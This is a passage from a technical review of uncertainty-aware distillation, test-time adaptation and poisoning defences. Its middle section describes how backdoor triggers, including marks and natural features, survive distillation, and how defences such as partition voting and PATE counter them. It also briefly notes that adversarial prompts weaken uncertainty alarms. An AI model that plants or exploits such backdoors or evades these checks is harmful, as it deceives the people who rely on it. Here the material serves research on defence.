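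The entropy weights added 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points to accuracy, much less than the teacher itself did. With 5,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so these gains are uncertain.

It is also unclear whether selectivity caused these results. Gore and colleagues report an average weight of 0.816, and multiplying the teacher's part of the loss by 0.816 for every picture would also shift the balance towards the true labels, but they did not test a constant weight. They also report an average entropy of 4.533 out of a maximum of 4.605, which implies an average weight of about 0.02, so one of these figures must be wrong. They acknowledge that entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and they tested only clean pictures.

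Instead of computing an uncertainty score, Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, change the loss. Their method replaces the KL divergence with a power divergence:

$$D_\lambda(p,q)=\frac{1}{\lambda(\lambda+1)}\sum_k p_k\left[\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right)^{\lambda}-1\right],\qquad \lambda=\tfrac23$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence. On CIFAR-100, the new loss improved on the method it modifies for 13 of 14 teacher-student pairs, by about half a percentage point on average. The test images were again clean.

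Týbl and Neumann's explanation for this gain in accuracy, that the loss reduces the influence of unreliable teachers, is doubtful. If a student correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher wrongly gives "dog" 0.95, the KL divergence is 2.65 and the power divergence is 5.19, so the new loss penalises the student more for disagreeing than KL divergence does. For a mild disagreement, 0.5 against 0.6, both are about 0.02. Softening the predictions first, as is common in distillation, makes the difference between the two losses much smaller but does not reverse it.

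The true labels offer a more direct way to correct a confident teacher. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, first retrain the teacher, rewarding higher entropy on examples that it finds difficult. If its top class is still wrong, they move some probability from that class to the correct one. The amount is

$$\delta=\min\big(0.5\,p_{\text{wrong}},\ 0.7\,(p_{\text{wrong}}-p_{\text{true}})\big)$$

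If the teacher gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05 on a blurred picture of a cat, $\delta$ is 0.475, so the student's target for "cat" becomes 0.525. In the example with 100 pictures, this adjustment raises the average target from 0.86 to 0.91 without any uncertainty score, but it works only if the labels are right.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on classifying short texts. A small student's average accuracy over five datasets rose from 88.2% with ordinary distillation to 92.5% with their method. The gain was largest, from 80.6% to 91.2%, on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. A larger student gained only one percentage point, because it already performed almost as well as the teacher. Students learned more from the retrained teacher than from the original, even though the retrained teacher was slightly less accurate.

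They also report a much lower calibration error on wrong answers, 0.28 on the bank questions compared with at least 0.75 for the other methods. Accuracy on wrong answers is zero, so this error is the student's average confidence when it is wrong. A low value is useful for abstaining, but a student that is underconfident about everything would also score well. The method had no advantage on news topics. The tests included texts from unknown categories but no corrupted texts.

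### Dropping updates by epistemic uncertainty

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, come closest to the procedure above, because they filter by mutual information. They distil large language models into smaller ones and estimate epistemic uncertainty from a few passes with dropout. Their rule, called Revival, skips a training update if the teacher's uncertainty $I_T$ is high compared with its own recent values and the student's uncertainty $I_S$ is low compared with its own:

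$$I_T>Q_\tau(I_T)\quad\text{and}\quad I_S<Q_\tau(I_S)$$

Here $Q_\tau$ is a running quantile, the value below which a fraction $\tau$ of past scores lie. The rule protects the student's confident predictions from an uncertain teacher. Unlike this rule, a plain filter would drop the example regardless of the student's uncertainty.

They applied Revival to several losses. Forward KL, the loss in the procedure above, pushes the student to cover every continuation of the text to which the teacher gives a reasonable probability. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions, which lets the student concentrate on fewer continuations. Their own loss, CaRE, uses forward KL where the teacher is more confident than the student and reverse KL elsewhere. The table shows how much Revival changed the average score on four sets of instructions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a reference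 answer.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | CaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | −0.05 | +1.14 | +0.90 |
| GPT-2 large | −0.38 | −0.28 | +0.46 |
| OPT-125M | −0.18 | +0.58 | +1.42 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −3.91 | −0.30 | +2.90 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.73 |

The filter helped all five students trained with CaRE but made all five trained with forward KL worse, some only slightly. Adding only an epistemic filter to standard distillation may therefore produce a worse student, although none of these tests involved corrupted inputs, where there might be more to filter out.

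It is also unclear whether the filter finds the teacher's mistakes. Sengupta and colleagues had another language model grade the teacher's answers for factual accuracy. The average was 25.2 out of 100 where Revival skipped the update and 28.6 where it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and they rightly avoid claiming that Revival targets false answers. In a separate analysis of distillation with a fixed loss and no filter, the teacher improved the student by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was uncertain. The teacher's uncertain outputs were mostly useless rather than harmful, which limits how much filtering them out could help.

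With three dropout passes, training took 42% longer for following instructions and about 170% longer for writing code. Sengupta and colleagues suggest using plain entropy where this is too slow. They argue that entropy closely tracks mutual information if each dropout pass gives a nearly certain prediction. That condition would often fail for a blurred picture that could be either a cat or a dog.

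### Uncertain examples can be worth learning

A filter also discards difficult examples that the teacher gets right, and some researchers deliberately favour difficult examples. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026), on pupils' mistakes in mathematics, treats an example as having little training value if the teacher is confident and correct. When the teacher is unreliable, the training relies more on the true labels. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) trains language models on their own attempts at reasoning problems, giving more weight to attempts that seem reliable and to those where the student's predictions are uncertain.

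These approaches can work with a surrogate if engineers keep the two networks' uncertainties separate. High uncertainty in the teacher is a reason to distrust the target, while in the student it suggests there is still something to learn. The most useful image of a blurred cat would therefore be one that the teacher classifies reliably but the student does not. However, *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* adds reliability to the student's uncertainty, so an unreliable attempt can still receive weight because the student is uncertain about it. To keep incorrect targets out of a surrogate's training, engineers should probably multiply the two instead, so that zero reliability always gives zero weight.

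### Teaching the student when to abstain

A student that never trained on blurred images of cats still gives them probabilities that add up to 1, so filtering the training pool does not make the student abstain on them. The student needs its own uncertainty score, and ordinary distillation may not preserve the teacher's.

Cui and Pei found that how well a student model reproduces its teacher's uncertainty depends on what the student learns from. They trained ten small language models on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, because a single answer doesn't show how much the teacher's answers vary. In contrast, student classifiers that learned only the teacher's top class for pictures of digits had about the same average entropy as the teacher, on both right and wrong predictions.

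For language models, Cui and Pei propose sampling several answers from the teacher and combining teacher and student in inverse proportion to their variances:

$$w_T=\frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2+1/\sigma_S^2}$$

If the teacher's variance is 4 and the student's is 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2. With three answers per question, similarity to the correct answer rose from 0.319 to 0.353. Plain averaging reached 0.352, so the weights added almost nothing to this score. The weights also would not exclude a consistent mistake, because a teacher that gives the same false answer every time has no variance and gets all the weight.

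If the teacher is an ensemble, standard distillation trains the student on the members' average prediction. This loses the distinction between disagreement among the members and ambiguity in the input, because both can produce the same average.

Wang and colleagues compared this with two ways of keeping the disagreement. One is to train the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, as evidential networks do. The other, their own method, is to train a credal student to learn the range of probabilities that the ensemble gives each class. For each class, the credal student outputs a probability for the final answer and the width of the range. It also outputs one number that specifies where the probabilities lie within the ranges. Engineers can use these outputs to reconstruct the lower and upper limits and compute the credal score.

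They trained all the networks in the table on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged detection over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.8% | 0.064 | none | 0.939 |
| Ensemble of five | 93.5% | 0.015 | 0.932 | 0.965 |
| Student of the average | 92.2% | 0.069 | none | 0.947 |
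| Dirichlet student | 91.1% | 0.038 | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Credal student | 92.2% | 0.067 | 0.965 | 0.956 |

The credal student's epistemic score detected corruption better than its teacher's mutual information, and about as well as its teacher's total uncertainty. The student trained only on clean pictures, so its scores for corrupted ones depend on how it extrapolates and cannot simply copy the ensemble's disagreement. Larger teachers, with up to 30 members, did not reliably produce better students. The credal student also did not keep the ensemble's good calibration, so its plain confidence is not a reliable basis for deciding when it should abstain.

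All the AUROCs are surprisingly high. Chau and colleagues measured 0.69 with a single network's entropy under the same 75 conditions, compared with 0.94 here. A gap this large probably comes from a difference in the test setup, so the table is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well any of them would detect blur elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested abstention more directly on microscope slides of lymph nodes, some containing tumours. They trained on slides from one manufacturer's scanners and tested on slides from two others. When they rejected the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.971 for the credal student and 0.959 for the ensemble. The ensemble reached 0.966 when they used total uncertainty instead. A student can learn to abstain usefully under a real distribution shift, using a fifth of the ensemble's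 computation. But this method copies all of the ensemble's predictions, including the unreliable ones. None of these distillation studies combines an epistemic filter with a student that abstains and then tests the result on corrupted inputs.

### Learning only from reliable test inputs

A network can also filter what it learns while in use. In test-time adaptation, it keeps adjusting its weights on incoming pictures to adapt to changes such as fog or a new camera. Because these pictures have no labels, the network learns from its own predictions. A common method adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of those predictions.

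Lowering the entropy of a prediction makes its leading class more probable, even if that class is wrong. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a cat in fog, an update raises that probability, and similar mistakes then look more reliable the next time predictions are selected. Researchers therefore try to update only on pictures that the network probably classifies correctly.

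*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses a selection rule from earlier work that requires two things. The entropy must be below a threshold, and the probability of the predicted class must fall sharply when the researchers cut the picture into patches and shuffle them. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x'$ is the shuffled picture, the second condition is

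$$p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x')>t$$

Suppose the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original picture. If shuffling lowers this to 0.3, the prediction depended on the cat's shape. If it only falls to 0.85, the prediction probably depends on texture or background, and the rule rejects the picture even though the network is confident. The shuffling test can catch some confident mistakes that an entropy threshold would accept.

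The filter evidently lets through too many wrong predictions. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) checked the selected pictures against their true labels on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The method selected 28% of the test pictures for updates, but only 15% were correctly predicted. If both figures are shares of all test pictures, the network was wrong on nearly half of those it learned from. If the 15% is a share of the selected pictures, it was wrong on 85% of them. PACS tests changes of style, which may be harder for a filter than mild noise.

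Stricter thresholds, however, leave few pictures to learn from. *POEM* (2025) found that entropy thresholds also exclude pictures whose predicted labels are mostly right, even though updating on them would help. Within the same range of entropy, some groups of pictures had much more accurate predicted labels than others, so entropy alone cannot identify the best pictures to learn from.

*Test-Time Adaptation for Tactile-Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts systems that combine touch with images, instead checks whether a prediction remains stable under small changes to the input. *SLM-TTA* (2025), which adapts language models that process speech, uses the model's confidence in individual output tokens (small units of text). It updates the model only on tokens whose top probability passes a threshold, and skips the update if there are none. All of these methods select predictions by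 confidence, entropy or stability under changes to the input, rather than by disagreement between plausible models.

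## Whether a surrogate leaves poisoned knowledge behind

A network trained on poisoned data can pass every ordinary test. In a typical attack, someone adds a small mark, such as a white square in one corner, to some of the training pictures and labels them all "dog". The trained network classifies unmarked pictures correctly but labels almost any marked picture "dog". Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and measure it by the attack success rate, the share of marked pictures that the network assigns to the attacker's class. A successful surrogate would stay accurate on unmarked pictures and ignore the mark.

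### Distillation on clean pictures

A surrogate might lose the hidden behaviour without any uncertainty filter. If the distillation pool contains no marked pictures, the student has no examples of the behaviour to copy. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* on six attacks, with 14 poisoned networks for each. The student started as a copy of the teacher, with about a fifth of the weights, mostly in the later layers, replaced by random values. It then learned from the teacher's outputs on clean, unlabelled pictures. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

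| Pictures used for distillation | Accuracy | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the poisoned teacher) | 92.7% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 2,500 unrelated photographs | 91.1% | 15.3% | 61.8% |
| A larger, more varied set of photographs | 92.0% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 82.6% | 18.0% | 83.9% |

With CIFAR-10 pictures, the student lost nearly all of the hidden behaviour and only about one percentage point of accuracy. Unrelated pictures were less reliable. The 61.8% comes from an attack whose mark is faint random noise over the whole picture. Using more unrelated photographs made this attack and two other subtle ones more successful. Pang and colleagues suggest that some photographs from the internet contain light noise that resembles the marks. If so, accidental corruption in the distillation pool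 can pass the hidden behaviour from teacher to student.

The contrast was sharper in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), where none of the ten hidden behaviours tested passed to students that learned from clean CIFAR-10 pictures. When students learned from computer-generated pictures or patches cut from a single unrelated photograph, between three and eight of the ten passed on with a success rate above 90%, depending on the distillation method.

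Some of these methods generate pictures on which the teacher and student disagree as much as possible. The student starts without the hidden behaviour, so a picture that triggers it in the teacher causes a large disagreement. The search may therefore recreate something like the mark. Favouring inputs on which the student is uncertain might cause the same problem. Some behaviours still passed to the student even though the patches did not contain the marks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's outputs on harmless pictures can also carry traces of a hidden behaviour.

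### Hidden behaviours tied to natural features

A natural feature is harder to leave out of a distillation pool than an artificial mark. If an attacker trains a teacher network to label any picture with a certain common pattern of light and dark as a dog, the teacher will display that behaviour during distillation because many clean pictures contain the pattern. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNet to compare four attacks based on artificial marks with two based on natural features.

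| Networks | Behaviour tied to | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Artificial marks | 97.7–99.98% | 0.1–0.8% |
| | Natural features | 99.95–100% | 96.2–96.7% |
| ResNet-18 to a half-width version | Artificial marks | 96.4–99.6% | 0.1–1.0% |
| | Natural features | 99.9–100% | 94.8–99.0% |

All the students learned from clean pictures. This matches the linear example from the previous section, where the student inherited a false weight only if the corresponding input varied in the distillation pool. On clean pictures, the parts of the teacher that produced the natural-feature behaviours were about as active as the rest of the network, while the parts that responded to artificial marks were mostly inactive.

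In another test, Lee and colleagues distilled the teachers on 50 ImageNet classes. The natural-feature behaviours survived with at least 94.7% success if the attacker's class was among the 50, but fell to 0% if it was missing. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bad relation has to be visible in the pool. But a student trained without examples of a class may never predict it, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table.

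The students also learned from true labels, which made up 30% of the loss. When Lee and colleagues raised this share to 50%, the success rate of one natural-feature behaviour fell from 94.8% to 52.5%, but that of the other fell only from 99.0% to 94.8%. Correct labels can therefore counteract a poisoned teacher, but not reliably.

### Whether the teacher is uncertain

If the bad relation does appear in the distillation pool, an uncertainty filter can remove it only where the teacher is uncertain. A poisoned network usually has low epistemic uncertainty about the hidden behaviour because it has trained on many examples of it. A deep ensemble would not help much either, because its members all train on the same poisoned data and would mostly agree on the wrong answer.

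A clean teacher can confidently misclassify altered pictures and so pass a backdoor to its student. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025) poisoned only the distillation pool. When they used marked pictures with false labels, giving more weight to the teacher's outputs reduced the attack's success rate, eventually almost to zero. But when they used altered pictures that the clean teacher assigned to the attacker's class, most versions of the attack succeeded on more than 90% of marked pictures, and the student's accuracy on clean pictures hardly fell.

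Ma and colleagues attribute the strongest attacks to confident teacher predictions and some of the weaker ones to less stable predictions. If they are right, an uncertainty filter would mostly catch attacks that were likely to fail anyway. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes under small alterations, but did not test this.

Unusually stable predictions may be a sign of poisoning. Hong and colleagues shuffled the channels, units that each detect one feature across the picture, in the last few layers of a poisoned teacher. Shuffling tends to change an ordinary prediction, which draws on many channels, but often leaves a hidden behaviour intact because it relies on a few strong ones. A score based on this difference separated marked pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.984. By this measure, a filter that keeps only the teacher's most stable predictions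 would keep the poisoned ones. Engineers might need to reject both the most and the least stable predictions, as Bomatter and Gouk did with unusually probable and improbable recordings.

However, a stable prediction doesn't reliably indicate poisoning. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an existing detector called STRIP, which flags a picture if overlaying other pictures barely changes the network's prediction. Only the last layers of the networks they used had been trained on the poisoned data. STRIP caught about 6% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

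### Hiding suspect labels from the student

Wrong labels from careless annotators are a milder problem, and here a student can do better than its teacher. Kaiser, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *Blind Knowledge Distillation for Robust Image Classification*, trained a student that never sees the teacher's score for the label a picture came with. If $\bar y$ is that label, $C$ is the number of classes, and $l^T_c$ and $l^S_c$ are the teacher's and student's raw scores for class $c$, the student's loss on one picture is

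$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\bar y}\big(l^T_c-l^S_c\big)^2$$

Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog". Early in training, the teacher might score "cat" 4, "dog" 3 and "truck" −2. The student learns only the 4 and the −2, so it learns that the animal looks like a cat. Later the teacher memorises the wrong label, and its scores might become 0, 8 and 0. The student then learns nothing useful from the picture, but it still doesn't learn to classify it as "dog". The drawback is that the student isn't given the teacher's score for the correct class on correctly labelled pictures either, so it has to infer that score from other pictures.

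Kaiser and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images that people had relabelled, with about 40% of the labels wrong in the worst set. During training, the teacher's accuracy fell while the student's held steady. They combined the two networks' predictions to estimate which labels were wrong, and gave those labels less weight in further training. At their middle threshold, this method found 91.5% of the wrong labels, and 83.4% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The final network's accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training and 93.2% for the best existing method.

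The method depends on networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. An attacker's mark is a general pattern, because it always appears with the same label. A network may learn it early, so the method's success with honest mistakes probably doesn't carry over to deliberate poisoning.

### Growing a clean network from a trusted core

Zhang and colleagues start with the examples they can trust instead of trying to find all the bad ones. They assume that an engineer takes a pretrained network and a set of training pictures from outside sources, and that either or both may be poisoned. Their method works in four steps:

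1. Select 1% of the pictures in each class. A selected picture must belong to the largest cluster of its class in every layer examined, and have largely the same neighbours in each of those layers.
2. Train the last layers on the remaining pictures while also training them on the selected ones with deliberately wrong labels. This disrupts what the network knows about clean pictures, so the pictures with the largest errors are probably clean, and the engineers add them to the trusted set.
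3. Damage the network's performance slightly, then let it recover on the trusted pictures by adjusting how much each channel contributes. Keep the channels that help most, about 90% of them, and reset the rest.
4. Train the reset channels and the last layers on the trusted pictures, gradually adding more until the trusted set holds 90% of the data.

In 212 of 225 tests, the first step selected no poisoned pictures. The finished networks had attack success rates below 10% whether the poison was in the pretrained network, in the training pictures, or in both with the same mark. Accuracy often improved because the reset channels could adapt to the new task. In one test on CIFAR-10, it rose from 84.4% to 87.6%. But under the same attack on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures, it fell from 76.2% to 64.6%.

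Zhang and colleagues also compared the third step, resetting and retraining the untrusted channels, with distillation. For one poisoned network adapted to photographs of house numbers, the attack still succeeded 50% to 58% of the time after distillation, but only 2.8% of the time after the third step. They attribute distillation's higher rate to stray digits in the photographs, which give a hidden behaviour more chances to pass to the student.

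The selection rule assumes that clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones in every class. Like the other defences so far, it has no guarantee, so a new attack might defeat it.

### Voting on separate parts of the data

Engineers can get a guarantee by letting each example reach only one network. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each, and lets the networks vote on every test picture. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example cannot move the others.

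Adding or removing an example can therefore change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If 40 networks vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", 14 changes leave "cat" ahead by 26 to 24, and 15 can produce a tie. In general, if the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

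additions or removals, and one more if $n_1-n_2$ is even and the tie-breaking rule favours the leader. Editing an example counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different part, so the same vote of 40 to 10 is safe against only 7 edits. If the attacker can change only labels and the formula ignores labels, the example stays in its part and the vote survives 14 changes.

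Disagreement becomes informative again because ten poisoned examples, which would reach every member of an ordinary ensemble, reach at most ten of these networks. The rest vote as they would have without the poisoned examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers marks that an attacker adds to test pictures, as long as the marks would not fool networks trained without the poisoned data.

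### What the guarantee costs

Splitting the data leaves each network with little training data. Fifty networks trained on CIFAR-10 would get 1,000 images each instead of 50,000. The number of networks, $k$, also limits the guarantee, since $\rho$ can never exceed half of $k$.

The table shows how many changes the method can withstand while guaranteeing correct answers on at least half of the test pictures. For false labels, Levine and Feizi used a version in which every network also learns from all the pictures without their labels.

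| Dataset | Examples added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Withstanding 600 false labels takes at least 1,200 networks, so each can have at most about 50 of the 60,000 labelled digits on average. Accuracy on clean digits was still above 93%, but even simple networks trained on all the digits reach about 99%. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine added pictures, too few to matter in many attacks. Pang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in most of their attacks, which would be 5,000 pictures. Voting might still resist such an attack, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

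*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several networks in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the networks learn as efficiently as possible from limited data. If this is right, large further gains may be impossible without networks that learn from fewer examples.

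### A student of the vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds a student to this kind of voting. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed it to protect sensitive data such as medical records. Teachers train on separate parts of the private data and vote on public pictures without labels. The student learns only the winning class, after the researchers add random noise to the vote counts $n_j$:

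$$\arg\max_j\,\big(n_j+\text{noise}_j\big)$$

*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, a 2021 paper on differential privacy that protects only labels, makes the key observation that a private example "taints at most one teacher". This property is also useful against poisoning.

Because of the noise, the student learns reliably only where many teachers agree. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which the noise has a scale of 20 votes. With two classes, a vote of 40 to 10 would then come out wrong about 20% of the time, but a vote of 200 to 50 only about 0.1% of the time. Strong agreement also reduces the loss of privacy per answer. Their students reached 98.00% accuracy on handwritten digits and 90.66% on house numbers, so the loss of accuracy can be modest on easy tasks. But as *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes, the method does not work as it stands without public pictures.

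PATE's formal guarantee is about privacy, and it gives only weak protection against poisoning. For the digits, adding one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{2.04}\approx 7.7$, apart from a negligible extra term. If the student would have learned some bad behaviour with a probability of 1%, one poisoned example could raise this to about 8%, and two to about 59%. With three, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection.

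A surrogate could get a stronger guarantee by using the vote without noise and keeping only pictures with a large lead. If the winning class leads by more than 20 votes, ten added or removed examples cannot have changed the label. The student then learns only labels that the clean data would also have produced, although the attacker could still influence which pictures pass the filter. The distillation pictures would also have to come from a trusted source, since Ma and colleagues showed that a poisoned pool can corrupt a student even when its teacher is clean.

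## Evidence from language models, medicine, driving and scientific instruments

Most of the results so far come from small photographs that researchers damaged with standard algorithms. Chatbots, hospitals and cars receive other kinds of input, and no benchmark includes everything that can go wrong with those inputs. The tests below cover some of them, but in every test researchers ran stored, altered or simulated inputs through a model in a laboratory. The researchers did not follow an uncertainty alarm in a working hospital or vehicle, so there is little evidence here about how well such alarms work in practice.

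### Estimating uncertainty in a large language model

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it works like a classifier with many thousands of classes that runs once per token. Its prompt can contain typos, worked examples with wrong answers, or false passages added by a search system. An ensemble could measure epistemic uncertainty as it does for images, but training several models with billions of weights each is too expensive for most purposes.

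Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small models instead. Many systems already have a small "draft" model that guesses the next few tokens for a large "target" model to check, which speeds up writing. Park and colleagues distil several drafts from the target, each on a different part of the data. If $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the drafts' predictions, $\bar q$ is their mean and $p_T$ is the target's average prediction, the epistemic score is

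$$\frac1K\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T)=\frac1K\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the distance between the drafts as a group and the target. The second term can make the score misleading. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and every draft gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the target gives it 0.1. The drafts agree completely, but the score is about 2.5 bits. It may be high only because the target has learned something that the small models have not.

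The target in the main test had 8 billion weights and the drafts had 3 billion each. Park and colleagues used three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights as a reference for the "true" epistemic uncertainty. Distillation reduced the error in estimating this reference by 37%, but did not help to find wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.784 with distilled drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 with an existing method that perturbs the target itself. Smaller drafts reached 0.778 with 58% of the existing method's computation. The questions contained no corruption, so it is unknown whether the uncertainty score would rise for a garbled question.

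### Wrong examples in the prompt

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, corrupted worked examples directly. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic of the form

$$z=ax+by \pmod p$$

The prompt contains up to 32 examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the network has to work out $a$ and $b$ from them. With $p=7$, the examples (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 5) imply that $a=3$ and $b=5$. For $x=2$ and $y=1$, the sum is $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 5 = 11$, and the answer is 4, the remainder after dividing by 7. If someone changes the 5 to a 2, the answer becomes 1.

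Qchohi and Rossi replaced the labels $z$ in the examples with random numbers at a chosen rate and left the final question intact. They estimated uncertainty with variational inference over all the weights and, separately, with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. As they corrupted more labels, accuracy fell smoothly and both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose. Epistemic uncertainty rose more with the Laplace approximation.

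An alarm needs this behaviour, but the split between the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't match their definitions. With clean prompts, adding examples lowered aleatoric uncertainty, which more data is not supposed to remove. This is probably because examples in a prompt don't change the network's weights. If the prompt is too short to determine $a$ and $b$, every sampled network gives similarly uncertain predictions, and the calculation counts this shared uncertainty as aleatoric. Missing knowledge about the task in the prompt can therefore be counted as aleatoric uncertainty, which is a reason to monitor total uncertainty.

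The network had six layers and could do only one kind of arithmetic. Qchohi and Rossi report trends, but not how well either score would identify individual corrupted prompts.

### Typing errors, real and artificial

*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several percentage points even in the largest models it tested, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as openly available models.

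Uncertainty scores for language models seem to tolerate mild typos but, as with pictures, resistance to accidental noise does not guarantee resistance to an adversary. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 methods on trivia and mathematics questions with two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Changing one or two characters in a question barely affected how well most methods predicted wrong answers. Adversarial instructions to answer confidently and without hesitation did more damage. They weakened many of the scores, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare several sampled answers held up better.

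Alarm thresholds also transferred poorly between kinds of question. Bakman and colleagues tested a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, and measured the share of Llama's wrong trivia answers that it caught. With thresholds set on trivia questions, the gap between that share and the intended share averaged 3.5 percentage points. With thresholds set on mathematics questions, the gap was 25.5 points. For semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are, the gap grew only from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

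*Unsure but Certain* (2026) compares artificial typos with real ones. It tests LLaDA, a language model that produces text by diffusion, on school mathematics problems. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | not given | 0.666 |
| Real human misspellings | 76.5% | 0.633 |
| Artificially swapped characters | 37% | 0.575 |

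The artificial errors harmed both the answers and the confidence score much more than the real misspellings did. According to the paper, the model could still solve most problems with real misspellings because the numbers were unchanged. A mathematics problem containing "aples" is easy to understand, but changing 12 to 21 changes the answer. The artificial test therefore exaggerated the damage from ordinary misspellings, although it may fairly represent input from people who mistype numbers.

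The paper also proposes a separate readout of the model's confidence. It raised the AUROC by 0.090 on artificial misspellings and to 0.781 on real ones, so the benefit was not limited to artificial errors.

### Irrelevant and false passages

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, supplies knowledge the model lacks, but the passages may be irrelevant or false.

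Irrelevant passages can raise a model's uncertainty, which is necessary if uncertainty is to serve as an alarm. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that the search had found. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, the lists of plausible answers described earlier. On two tasks, checking facts in dialogues and answering questions about a large body of code, the random documents made most systems less accurate and their prediction sets larger. The random documents made little difference on a set of programming questions, which the model answered well without any documents.

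False passages are more dangerous, because they can give the model a clear reason to choose a wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) had a language model rewrite correct passages into plausible but misleading ones. They then sampled 15 answers per question from each of three models, without a passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one. In all three models, epistemic uncertainty tended to fall, when it should have risen, on questions that the model mostly got right on its own but mostly got wrong after reading the misleading passage.

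This result needs some qualification because Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which the false passage had changed the model's answer. That excluded questions on which the model was uncertain whether to follow the passage or what it had learned in training. Their prompt also told the model to answer strictly from the sources provided, so part of its confidence may reflect certainty about what was in the passage.

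Their epistemic score is doubtful too. It is the vacuity score from evidential networks, calculated by treating the highest raw scores for possible next tokens as evidence. For two tokens with raw scores of 20 and 18, the vacuity is 0.05. Raising both scores by 20 lowers it to 0.025 without changing the two tokens' probabilities. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not push the overall level of the raw scores to reflect the model's knowledge.

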